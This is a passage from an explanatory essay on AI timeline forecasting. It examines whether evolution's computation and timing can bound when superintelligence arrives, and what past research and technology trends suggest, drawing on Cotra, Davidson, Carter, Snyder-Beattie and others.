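The world uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so this calculation would take all of the world's energy for about 35,000 years. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), a review of criticisms of Cotra's figure, gives the energy Earth receives from the Sun as about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. The calculation would need all of that for about five years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 6,000 years of the world's economic output.

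The efficiency limit is uncertain by about a factor of five in each direction, so the requirement could be anywhere from one to 27 years of sunlight. Anywhere in that range, fivefold annual growth can't continue for the 20 years in the table if developers depend on chips like these and on energy produced on Earth. After about 14 years, a single run would use a year of the world's energy even on chips at the limit, and it would still be 4.5 orders of magnitude short of the anchor.

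The calculation is physically possible. The Sun gives off 2 × 10²⁵ joules in less than a tenth of a second, so an industry in space could in principle collect enough energy. Ho and colleagues also left out reversible computing, which avoids most of the heat by not erasing information. Either approach would require technology or industry on a scale that doesn't exist.

Better algorithms are a more realistic way to close the gap. If they lowered the requirement by the five orders of magnitude that Cotra allowed, the energy needed would drop to about a third of what the world uses in a year, or about 3.5% of world energy use over ten years. That would be an enormous project, but a conceivable one.

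Most of Cotra's other anchors are far below the energy limit. Three of them assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a brain. They differ in their "horizon", the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The last column shows how long the whole world's energy supply would have to run chips at the efficiency limit:

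| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | World energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 0.1 seconds |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 2 minutes |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 9 hours |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 4 days |
| Neural network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% | 35 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 35,000 years |

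The energy limit therefore rules out little of what Cotra thought likely. It mainly means that developers could not reach the ceiling itself on Earth without much better algorithms or a different kind of computer.

### The missing environment

Cotra counted only the computation that neurons perform. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, which Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, thought could add many orders of magnitude to the estimate. Sempere compared this to AlphaGo, which could not have learned Go without a simulated board.

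The computation needed to simulate an environment depends on how much detail the animals need. Sempere estimated that the video game Minecraft uses about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running it for the whole of evolutionary time would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and that a supercomputer simulating the atmosphere would add 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

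But those figures are for a single simulation shared by every animal. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, more than ten million times the anchor. If only ten billion larger animals needed one, it would be 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the anchor. The objection is therefore serious only if even the smallest animals needed detailed worlds.

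*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes much further, arguing that neurons have no special status in evolution, because selection acts on DNA, and an animal's heart, gut and surroundings affect its survival just as its brain does. A true ceiling would then have to include all of them, molecule by molecule. The post assumes one operation per atom per second, with 10²⁸ atoms in a person, 10¹⁰ people and a factor of a million for other life and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. (The post gives 10⁷⁰, an error that Ahuja and Schmidt corrected.) No foreseeable computer could perform that many operations, so on this view evolution provides no practical ceiling.

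Erdil limited such estimates by the energy that reached Earth, since evolution had no more than that to use, however it worked. Under Landauer's principle, a year of that energy could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits at the temperature of outer space. He then lowered this number to account for Earth's warmer surface, the many erasures in each operation, the inefficiency of real physical systems, and energy that had nothing to do with evolution. This left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this limit was still too generous. They assumed that living things turn energy into computation about as efficiently as the human body does, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. Using the brain's efficiency instead gave 6 × 10⁴⁰. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure.

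These results support her count of the computation that evolution did. They don't settle how much energy it would take to repeat that computation, because simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge.

A better reply to the objection is that nobody needs to repeat evolution. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with Sempere, wasn't sure that Cotra had meant a literal simulation. Her claim can also mean that human-designed methods will search about as efficiently as natural selection, whatever they learn from. Language models learn from text that people have already written, which takes almost no computation to simulate. This makes the ceiling easier to believe, but it also weakens the argument for it, because evolution proves only that intelligence can emerge from a long search in a rich world. It is less clear that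 an equally long search through text would do as well. Sempere thought the objection should change most people's timelines only slightly.

### How wasteful selection is

Other critics think the evolution anchor is far too high, and Cotra largely agreed. The number of worms depends on how much food and space they have, and nothing keeps it near the number that would evolve intelligence with the least computation. Natural selection is also a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a flood and a stupid one can have many offspring. Researchers could use smaller populations and test directly for the abilities they want.

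Cotra also pointed out how little computation AI had needed for abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP in training. At 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the world's nervous systems perform that many operations in a hundredth of a second, yet AlphaStar was clearly more capable than the first animals with neurons. The comparison somewhat exaggerates AI's advantage, because people designed AlphaStar using brains that evolution had already produced, and AlphaStar could do only one thing. Even so, such a large difference is hard to explain unless much of evolution's computation contributed nothing to intelligence.

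This makes 10⁴¹ a poor estimate of what developers will actually need, though it still serves as a ceiling. Marius Hobbhahn, a later reviewer, would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% for this reason. Each tenfold reduction researchers can make in the computation required brings the date forward by 1.4 years at fivefold annual growth and by about 8 years at the slowest rate in the earlier table.

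### Yudkowsky's critique and the record since 2020

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, attacked the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, he argued that progress in AI comes from new kinds of algorithm, so the amount of computation one kind of system needs for intelligence is a poor guide to how much another needs. No amount of computing power would have turned ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, into GPT-3. He expected new methods to make AI arrive much sooner than Cotra predicted, and proposed discarding the biological anchors. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the approach to a Victorian scientist predicting spaceships by working out when ships would be as big as the moon.

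Carl Shulman, among others, replied that most progress in software comes from better hardware. He argued that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after they get that much, so the growth of computing power is still a good guide to when superintelligence will arrive.

Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the original error to her assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. She had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, and said that she had researched this part of her model the least. The actual improvement was about 200% a year. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, her model implied that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected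 figures, Tom Davidson's later version of her model gives 2030.

Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. But Astral Codex Ten finds that no new kind of algorithm had displaced deep learning by 2026, and that progress had mostly followed the smooth trends Cotra relied on. The choice of anchor also mattered less than either side supposed, since dropping every anchor except the neural network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates.

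The critique is a weaker argument against the ceiling than against the forecast. If people invent better methods than evolution's, they will need less computation than it used, and the ceiling holds. The ceiling would fail if researchers had 10⁴¹ FLOP and still didn't know how to set up a search that worked. Cotra assumed that they could find a way within a few years. Jennifer Lin, another reviewer, was less confident, because evolution could try kinds of brain that have far more complicated wiring than existing networks and that nobody yet knows how to describe to a computer. She thinks transformative AI will probably need a more efficient approach than deep learning, and can imagine the necessary breakthroughs taking much longer than 30 years. Cotra's count can't rule that out, because it limits only how much computation a search needs, not how long people might take to design one.

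## What the timing of evolution's steps says about difficulty

Evolution took about four billion years to get from the first life to people, but only six or seven million to get from the last common ancestor of people and chimpanzees to people. These dates are limited evidence of how hard each step was, because they come from a single planet, and nobody would be here to study them if intelligence hadn't evolved on it. The long wait seems to suggest that intelligence is very hard to produce, in which case the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP may be too low to serve as a ceiling. The final stretch seems to have been easy, since it was so short, and AI might likewise go from animal ability to superhuman ability with little warning.

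### Why success on Earth proves little

Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too, and within this century. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this argument works only if evolution didn't depend on extraordinary luck.

Human-level intelligence might eventually evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds where intelligence evolved contain anyone to look at the evidence.

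If intelligence evolved on Earth through rare luck, the upper estimate of the computation needed for a search that copied evolution would rise. If only one in a million planets like Earth evolved intelligence, the search would need about a million Earth-sized attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ did, no computer could complete the search.

Whether our existence is evidence against such luck depends on how people should reason about which of the possible observers they are, a question philosophers haven't settled. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading answers with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows this finds that she is in room 7 and wonders how the coin landed.

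Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone in the heads world lives in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of people in the tails world do, so seeing that she is in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence for worlds with more people. Before she sees her room number, she should therefore think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing the number then makes the odds even.

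Under self-sampling alone, our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because all observers come from planets where it did. Under self-indication, someone who began with even odds should consider easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as evolution that required extreme luck, because easy evolution would produce that many times more planets with people like us. No fossil evidence could outweigh that factor. Intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system, but self-indication rules out the degree of luck that would make the ceiling useless.

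The self-indication assumption is hard to accept because anyone who gives even the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many people like us would have to become certain that we live in one, without any astronomical evidence. Forecasters who accept this can keep the ceiling, to within a few orders of magnitude, but others need evidence that the selection effect couldn't have produced.

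### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The selection effect guarantees only that everything human intelligence required evolved at least once. Where any of it evolved again in animals that aren't our ancestors, extraordinary luck is a poor explanation.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

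These cases cover almost all of the 600 million years in Cotra's count. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce life or complex cells, but those steps happened long before her count begins, and AI developers don't have to repeat them.

Shulman and Bostrom still see ways the evolution of human intelligence could have depended on luck. A crow's brain may work in a way that can't develop much further, just as a chess program can beat anyone at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. The worm-like ancestor may also have had some rare feature that made all the later brains possible. Similarly, eyes developed in many separate lines of animals, but they all rely on proteins and control genes that the common ancestor already had.

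No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence of difficulty, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible readings of the animal evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from animals like crows, the step from them to people may have been very improbable, or the common ancestor of these animals and people may have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend. The evidence is consistent with all three.

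### The spacing of hard steps

The dates of evolution's steps offer another way around the selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that the time humans took to appear on Earth is within a factor of about two of the Sun's lifetime. He saw no reason for the average time evolution needs to produce intelligent life to match a star's lifetime, so he expected it to be either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where intelligent life happened to evolve within the star's lifetime.

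He attributed the delay to one or two hard steps, which are transitions so improbable that they would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

The spacing of such steps follows from a short calculation. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that each has a constant chance λ per year of happening once the previous one has happened. The probability density of a history with waits t₁, t₂, … tₙ is

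λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ)

Let T be the time the planet stays habitable. If each step's expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than T, then every exponent is close to zero and every exponential is close to 1. That leaves λ₁λ₂…λₙ, which is the same for any set of waits that fits into T. On planets that succeed, the dates of the steps are therefore spread like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and by symmetry every gap has the same average length:

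mean gap = T / (n + 1)

How improbable the steps are doesn't affect their spacing, only the share of planets that complete them all, which is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. If one step became a million times less likely, a millionth as many planets would produce observers, but those observers would see the same spacing.

An early date is therefore poor evidence that a step was easy. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) argues that the origin of life could have been very improbable even though life appeared soon after Earth became habitable. In his example, which Shulman and Bostrom quote, a person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks' average picking times range from 0.01 to 100 hours. In one successful attempt, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and those times don't show which lock normally takes an hour and which takes a hundred. Even a lock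 that normally took a million years would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

Applying the formula to Earth requires T, the length of its habitable window. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) starts the window with the first oceans, at least 4.2 billion years ago, and estimates that the brightening Sun will make complex life impossible in another 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. If one billion years are left, T is 5.2 billion. The time left is one of the gaps, so 5.2/(n + 1) should be about 1, which gives roughly four hard steps. The result is about five steps if 0.8 billion years are left, or three if 1.3 billion are left.

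Random gaps vary a lot, so other numbers of steps are possible too. The chance that the last of n hard steps comes at least a billion years before the window closes is (4.2/5.2)ⁿ:

| Hard steps | Mean gap, billion years | Chance of at least a billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 43% |
| 7 | 0.65 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 in 2 billion |

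So evolution can't have needed hundreds of lucky breakthroughs in sequence, in the design of the brain or anything else. This rules out one way intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but it limits only the number of hard steps, not the difficulty of each one. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the dates as well as one with odds of one in ten.

The model also leaves out dead ends. If nervous systems evolved quickly on most planets, but the first kind to appear took over and usually couldn't develop into a human-like brain, most planets would fail for good. The successful ones would have no delay, so their dates wouldn't show how unlikely their success was.

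### Luck or oxygen

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated how hard the steps were, rather than assuming they were hard and estimating how many there were, as Carter did. They chose four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. Before taking the dates into account, they treated every order of magnitude between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁰ billion years as equally likely for each step's expected wait.

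The three-step version, which leaves out sex, starts with a 27% probability that intelligence had more than a 1% chance of evolving while Earth was habitable. Accounting for the dates lowers that probability to 0.2%. The dates are strong evidence against very short expected waits, but they can't rule out extremely long ones, because observers would see much the same history whether a step normally took a hundred billion years or a trillion times longer.

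Their estimate of how rare intelligence is therefore depends largely on the range of expected waits they started with. They would have had to cap each step's expected wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving. They consider such a cap unrealistic, since a step that requires one exact combination of many parts could take almost any length of time. This is a fair reason to allow for very long waits, but the fossils don't show that any step was that unlikely.

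Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.87 billion that the formula gives for five steps in 5.2 billion years. Mills and colleagues accept that this match makes the model more plausible.

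The match is less impressive than it looks, because the candidate steps are more evenly spaced than is typical under the model. Random points usually bunch together. With five hard steps, the shortest of the four gaps between them would average about 0.2 billion years and the longest about 1.8 billion. The shortest gap between the candidates is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years, and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion.

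Mills and colleagues think the steps may have happened late because the environment didn't allow them earlier. People can't live permanently with less than about 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere didn't stay above that level until roughly 400 million years ago. However easily brains evolve, people couldn't have lived here permanently for the first 91% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need oxygen too, and probably couldn't have appeared in the first half of Earth's history. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us, but oxygen is an obvious candidate.

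They also doubt that a step must have been improbable because it seems to have happened only once. The first species to make it may have prevented others from doing so, or others may have made it and died out without a trace. The ancestor of plants and algae acquired its photosynthetic organs by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this was unique. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived a billion years earlier and died out, we would almost certainly not know about it.

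Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. In a reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson maintains that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the facts reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if evolution spent part of the time waiting for conditions to change. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which the last steps had to wait for oxygen. This made fast evolution more likely, but they still found a probability of more than 60% that intelligence had less than a one in 10¹² chance of evolving. Even if the steps came late because they had to wait for oxygen, they could still have been hard once it arrived.

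AI forecasters can't use the four billion years evolution took as a measure of how hard it is to design a mind, whether Carter or Mills and colleagues are right about the timing. Carter attributes it to luck and observer selection, while Mills and colleagues attribute it to the atmosphere, a limit that wouldn't apply to computers because they don't need oxygen.

### From apes to people

The last six or seven million years are more interesting for AI, because life, cells and nervous systems were already in place. Over that time our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) puts human brains at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If training runs grow 3.6-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about 13 months.

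Yudkowsky thinks most of the change from ape brain to human brain was in how the brain works, not in its size. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain were a human brain, our ancestors would have evolved one much sooner. The growth in brain size therefore can't be converted directly into months of computer progress.

Yudkowsky sees no sign that each improvement in intelligence took evolution ten times as long as the one before, so he concludes that improvements didn't get sharply harder. He also points out that the brain grew despite its energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If better brain design had left little to gain from extra thinking, evolution would have shrunk the brain to save energy, so he concludes that better design made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. He infers that an AI able to improve its own design could also keep making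 large gains, without needing exponentially more hardware for each one.

This is decent evidence against a barrier just below human level, but much weaker evidence about the pace of progress above it. Yudkowsky himself says selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. If so, progress could have stayed steady even as each improvement got harder. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours, which suggests the benefits of size had levelled off by then. He replies that extra size may have stopped helping people have children even if it still made them cleverer.

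The same comparison appears in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI argues that human and chimpanzee brains are broadly similar but produce radically different results because people crossed one or more thresholds. It says AI could cross thresholds too, and improve suddenly after a long period of modest progress. MIRI would not be surprised by superintelligence within two to five years, and would be surprised if it took more than twenty. But it bases those figures on recent progress and investment, and admits that it has no formal method for calculating a date. The comparison with apes supports MIRI's view that the date is hard to predict, but doesn't make an early date more likely than a late one.

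The rival explanation is that people's main advantage is language and the culture it lets them accumulate. A chimpanzee has to discover most things for itself, while a person can learn what thousands of earlier generations found out. On this view, a fairly small change in the brain made language possible, and the enormous difference between chimpanzees and modern civilisation built up afterwards. The timing fits this view, since *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago and the earliest known art is about 80,000 years old, while farming and science came much later, with no comparable growth in the brain.

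Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised among people still doesn't learn grammar or algebra. The evidence doesn't settle how much credit belongs to cleverer individuals and how much to accumulated knowledge, which Yudkowsky treats as a problem to solve. Forecasts depend heavily on the answer. If individual brains made most of the difference, a modest improvement on the human brain might have effects as dramatic as the last one. If culture did, the gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, which can happen only once, and language models have already had much of that benefit because they learn from what people have written.

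Either explanation could involve a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language may have required a particular combination of genetic changes that were useless on their own, though other researchers think it evolved gradually, like the eye. Mills and colleagues doubt that any single human ability is unique, since tool use, problem-solving and communication all exist in other animals.

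The stretch could have been short even if it included a hard step. The wait for one lucky change could have begun with the first animals, hundreds of millions of years earlier, and ended at any time. If that change was the last hard step, observers would appear soon afterwards and see a short final stretch. Two hard steps in that time are much less likely. If there were four hard steps in total and the last was recent, the chance that another fell within the previous seven million years is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that the stretch included at most one hard step. The 0.5% figure assumes that steps are permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, found that if disasters can undo a step, and complex life suffers most from them, hard steps cluster towards the present.

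### How far the ceiling holds

The timing of evolution's steps doesn't give a lower bound on the time until superintelligence. Evolution's pace depended on the length of generations, the rise of oxygen and perhaps luck, none of which constrains research. The evolutionary record also contains no example of the step beyond human level. Evolution may have stopped where it did for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of intelligence, such as the limit the birth canal puts on head size.

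The ceiling on computation is still useful, provided that the last stretch of evolution, between animals like crows and us, wasn't too improbable. Convergent evolution makes extreme luck unlikely between the first simple brains and those animals, but one improbable step could remain after that. If only one in a million planets with such animals went on to produce people, a blind search would have to repeat the last stretch about a million times. At about 3% of Cotra's count each time, the total would be around 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, or 4.5 orders of magnitude above the evolution anchor. That would add about 6 years to the wait if computing power grew fivefold a year and about 37 years at the slowest rate considered earlier. But the dates don't rule out much longer odds, and at one in 10³⁰ the ceiling would be too high to be useful.

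AI now provides better evidence about that step than fossils do. Language is the leading candidate for something that only people evolved, and machines have learned to use it from human text, without repeating whatever luck produced it. Today's models are bad at learning continuously from experience, but crows and octopuses do it well, so that ability probably didn't need extraordinary luck to evolve. It is therefore hard to name an ability that AI lacks and that was probably a hard step for evolution. But the abilities that evolved repeatedly had hundreds of millions of years to do so, so their repeated evolution tells us little about how many years researchers will need.

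## What past rates of technological progress can bound

The history of technology is a more direct guide than evolution to how many years research takes, because it records people trying to build particular things. Forecasters have used it to estimate how long ambitious projects take, how often a technology jumps ahead of its trend, and whether world economic growth is likely to accelerate sharply again. These estimates don't depend on a theory of intelligence, so they could be right even if current views of how AI will develop are wrong.

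### Seventy years without success

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it rose on each of the last N days. He assumed that a sunrise has the same unknown chance every day, and that at the start every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. This gives his rule of succession:

chance of a sunrise tomorrow = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

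Laplace's rule adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. It also applies to an unbroken run of failures. AI research began as a field at a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, and 70 years of work have not yet produced a machine that matches people at everything. On Laplace's assumptions, the chance of success is 1 in 72 next year and N/(71 + N) within N years, which is 12% for ten years and 50% for 71 years.

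Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this calculation with data up to 2020 and explained why he didn't trust it. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost), which is a lower threshold than superintelligence. Laplace's rule implies that AI research, a new field in 1956, had a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. Counting each month instead raises the chance for the first ten years to 99%.

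Davidson's solution was to start from a much lower chance. If the first year had a 1 in X chance of success, then after n failed years the next year has a chance of 1 in X + n. To find the chance of failing for another N years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure, and most of the terms cancel:

chance of N more failures = (X + n − 1) / (X + n − 1 + N)

Davidson's central estimate for the first year was 1 in 300, which gives a field about a 25% chance of success in its first century. With 70 failed years, the chance of success within N years is then N/(369 + N). Other starting points give very different results:

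| Chance in the first year | Success within 10 years | Within 100 years | Median wait, years | 80% interval, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 58% | 71 | 8–639 |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 37% | 169 | 19–1,521 |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 21% | 369 | 41–3,321 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 1,069 | 119–9,621 |

Seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, because someone who expected a wait of centuries shouldn't be surprised by a wait of decades. A forecaster who thinks success in the near future is very unlikely must therefore have thought from the start that the problem would take hundreds or thousands of years, because AI's failures so far can't by themselves justify such a low estimate.

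The intervals are so wide because the method treats the difficulty of the problem as almost unknown. Whatever the starting chance, the late end of the 80% interval is 81 times as far away as the early end. The tail is so long that the average wait is infinite.

The date when we start counting matters less. Davidson considered starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. Starting then would shorten the median wait in the third row from 369 years to 325.

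If general AI requires several separate abilities, it can hardly have been as likely to arrive in 1957 as it is now. Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete two tasks or a hundred, keeping the chance of success in the first century the same. His estimate for success by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred, because these models move probability from the early decades to later ones. They don't assume how many tasks are unfinished, so there may be only one left. Knowing that AI still lacks several unrelated abilities would justify a lower estimate.

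A critic commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, calls the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson accepts that research isn't really a series of independent attempts, but argues that the method is still a reasonable way to spread probability over how much effort the problem might need, and that the results depend mainly on the starting chance. That is a fair defence of the formula, but the starting chance is the number he had the least evidence for. He called his arguments for it fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

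### Counting research instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do, so Davidson tried a second version, which counts each 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI as one attempt. He assumed that a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, the average for the American research workforce since 1930, and took 11% as his central figure for AI. Growth of 11% gives about ten and a half attempts a year, compared with about four at 4.3%, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years of research in a typical field.

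A third version counts each 1% increase in the size of the largest training run as an attempt. Davidson assumed that about five doublings of computing power have the same effect as one doubling of total research. Under that assumption, a tenfold increase in the size of the largest run counts as about 11 ordinary years.

With a 1 in 300 chance in the first ordinary year, Davidson's assumptions give these results from 2026:

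| What counts as an attempt | Success within 10 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1% more total research, growing 11% a year | 5% | 34% |
| A 1% larger training run, growing 3.6-fold a year for ten years and 1.3-fold a year after that | 10% | 25% |

The last row starts from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run used earlier to measure the distance to the evolution anchor. That is close to what Davidson's cautious scenario allowed for 2036, a $100 million training run on chips a hundred times cheaper to use. Developers have therefore made in about six years most of the attempts that he cautiously expected to take sixteen.

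The figures for a century are less reliable than those for a decade. At 11% a year, AI research would grow about 34,000-fold in a century, which would be impossible with human researchers alone. If the amount of research done each year stopped growing now, the chance of success within a century would drop from 34% to about 11%. In the version based on training runs, the chance doesn't reach 50% until the largest run grows by another 48 orders of magnitude. Energy limits would stop that growth long before then, so this version has no attainable median date.

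Davidson combined the three versions and gave some weight to the possibility that general AI is impossible. In 2021 his central estimates of the chance of general AI were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has better data on waiting times than most fields, because we usually know when a problem was posed and when it was solved. AI Impacts listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still unsolved halves about every 100 years. The best-fitting curve has a half-life of 117 years, which gives an open conjecture about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year.

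On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed yesterday. If general AI were a problem of this kind, it would have a 6% chance of arriving within ten years, a 45% chance within a hundred, and a 90% chance within about 390. Davidson's central estimate takes more than 3,300 years to reach 90%. Much of that difference arises because the curve for conjectures uses a single known rate, while Davidson has to allow for the possibility that the true rate for AI is extremely low.

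The conjectures on the list are not a fair sample. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were eventually solved, which makes the typical wait look too short, but they may also pay more attention to ones that turned out to be hard, which makes it look too long. Davidson considered this the least informative of his comparisons because he doubted that building general AI is much like proving a theorem.

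Waiting times also depend on who does the work, and AI has begun to change that. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models solved more than half of the problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, with varying amounts of human help. Scientific American reports that in at least two cases a language model found an original proof of an unsolved problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with little human input. These were niche problems, so they don't show that famous conjectures will now be resolved quickly. But a half-life based on centuries of unaided human work is no longer a reliable guide to the next century of mathematics, and the same could become true of AI research.

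### Technologies that jumped ahead

A steady rate would be a poor guide if technologies often made a century's progress at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

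They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them of more than a century. Many of these came from trends with patchy data. Only 14 of the jumps of over a century were clear departures from a well-established trend, and just ten events produced them. Some of the large jumps the group measured were:

| Event | What improved | Size of jump, years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
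| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

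Some of these jumps came from a new physical process. Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei instead of chemical bonds, and the telegraph sent messages by electricity instead of by ship. The builders of the *Great Eastern* made a much larger ship than anyone else had, without a comparable discovery. A jump in AI could likewise come from a new method or from one company spending far more than its rivals.

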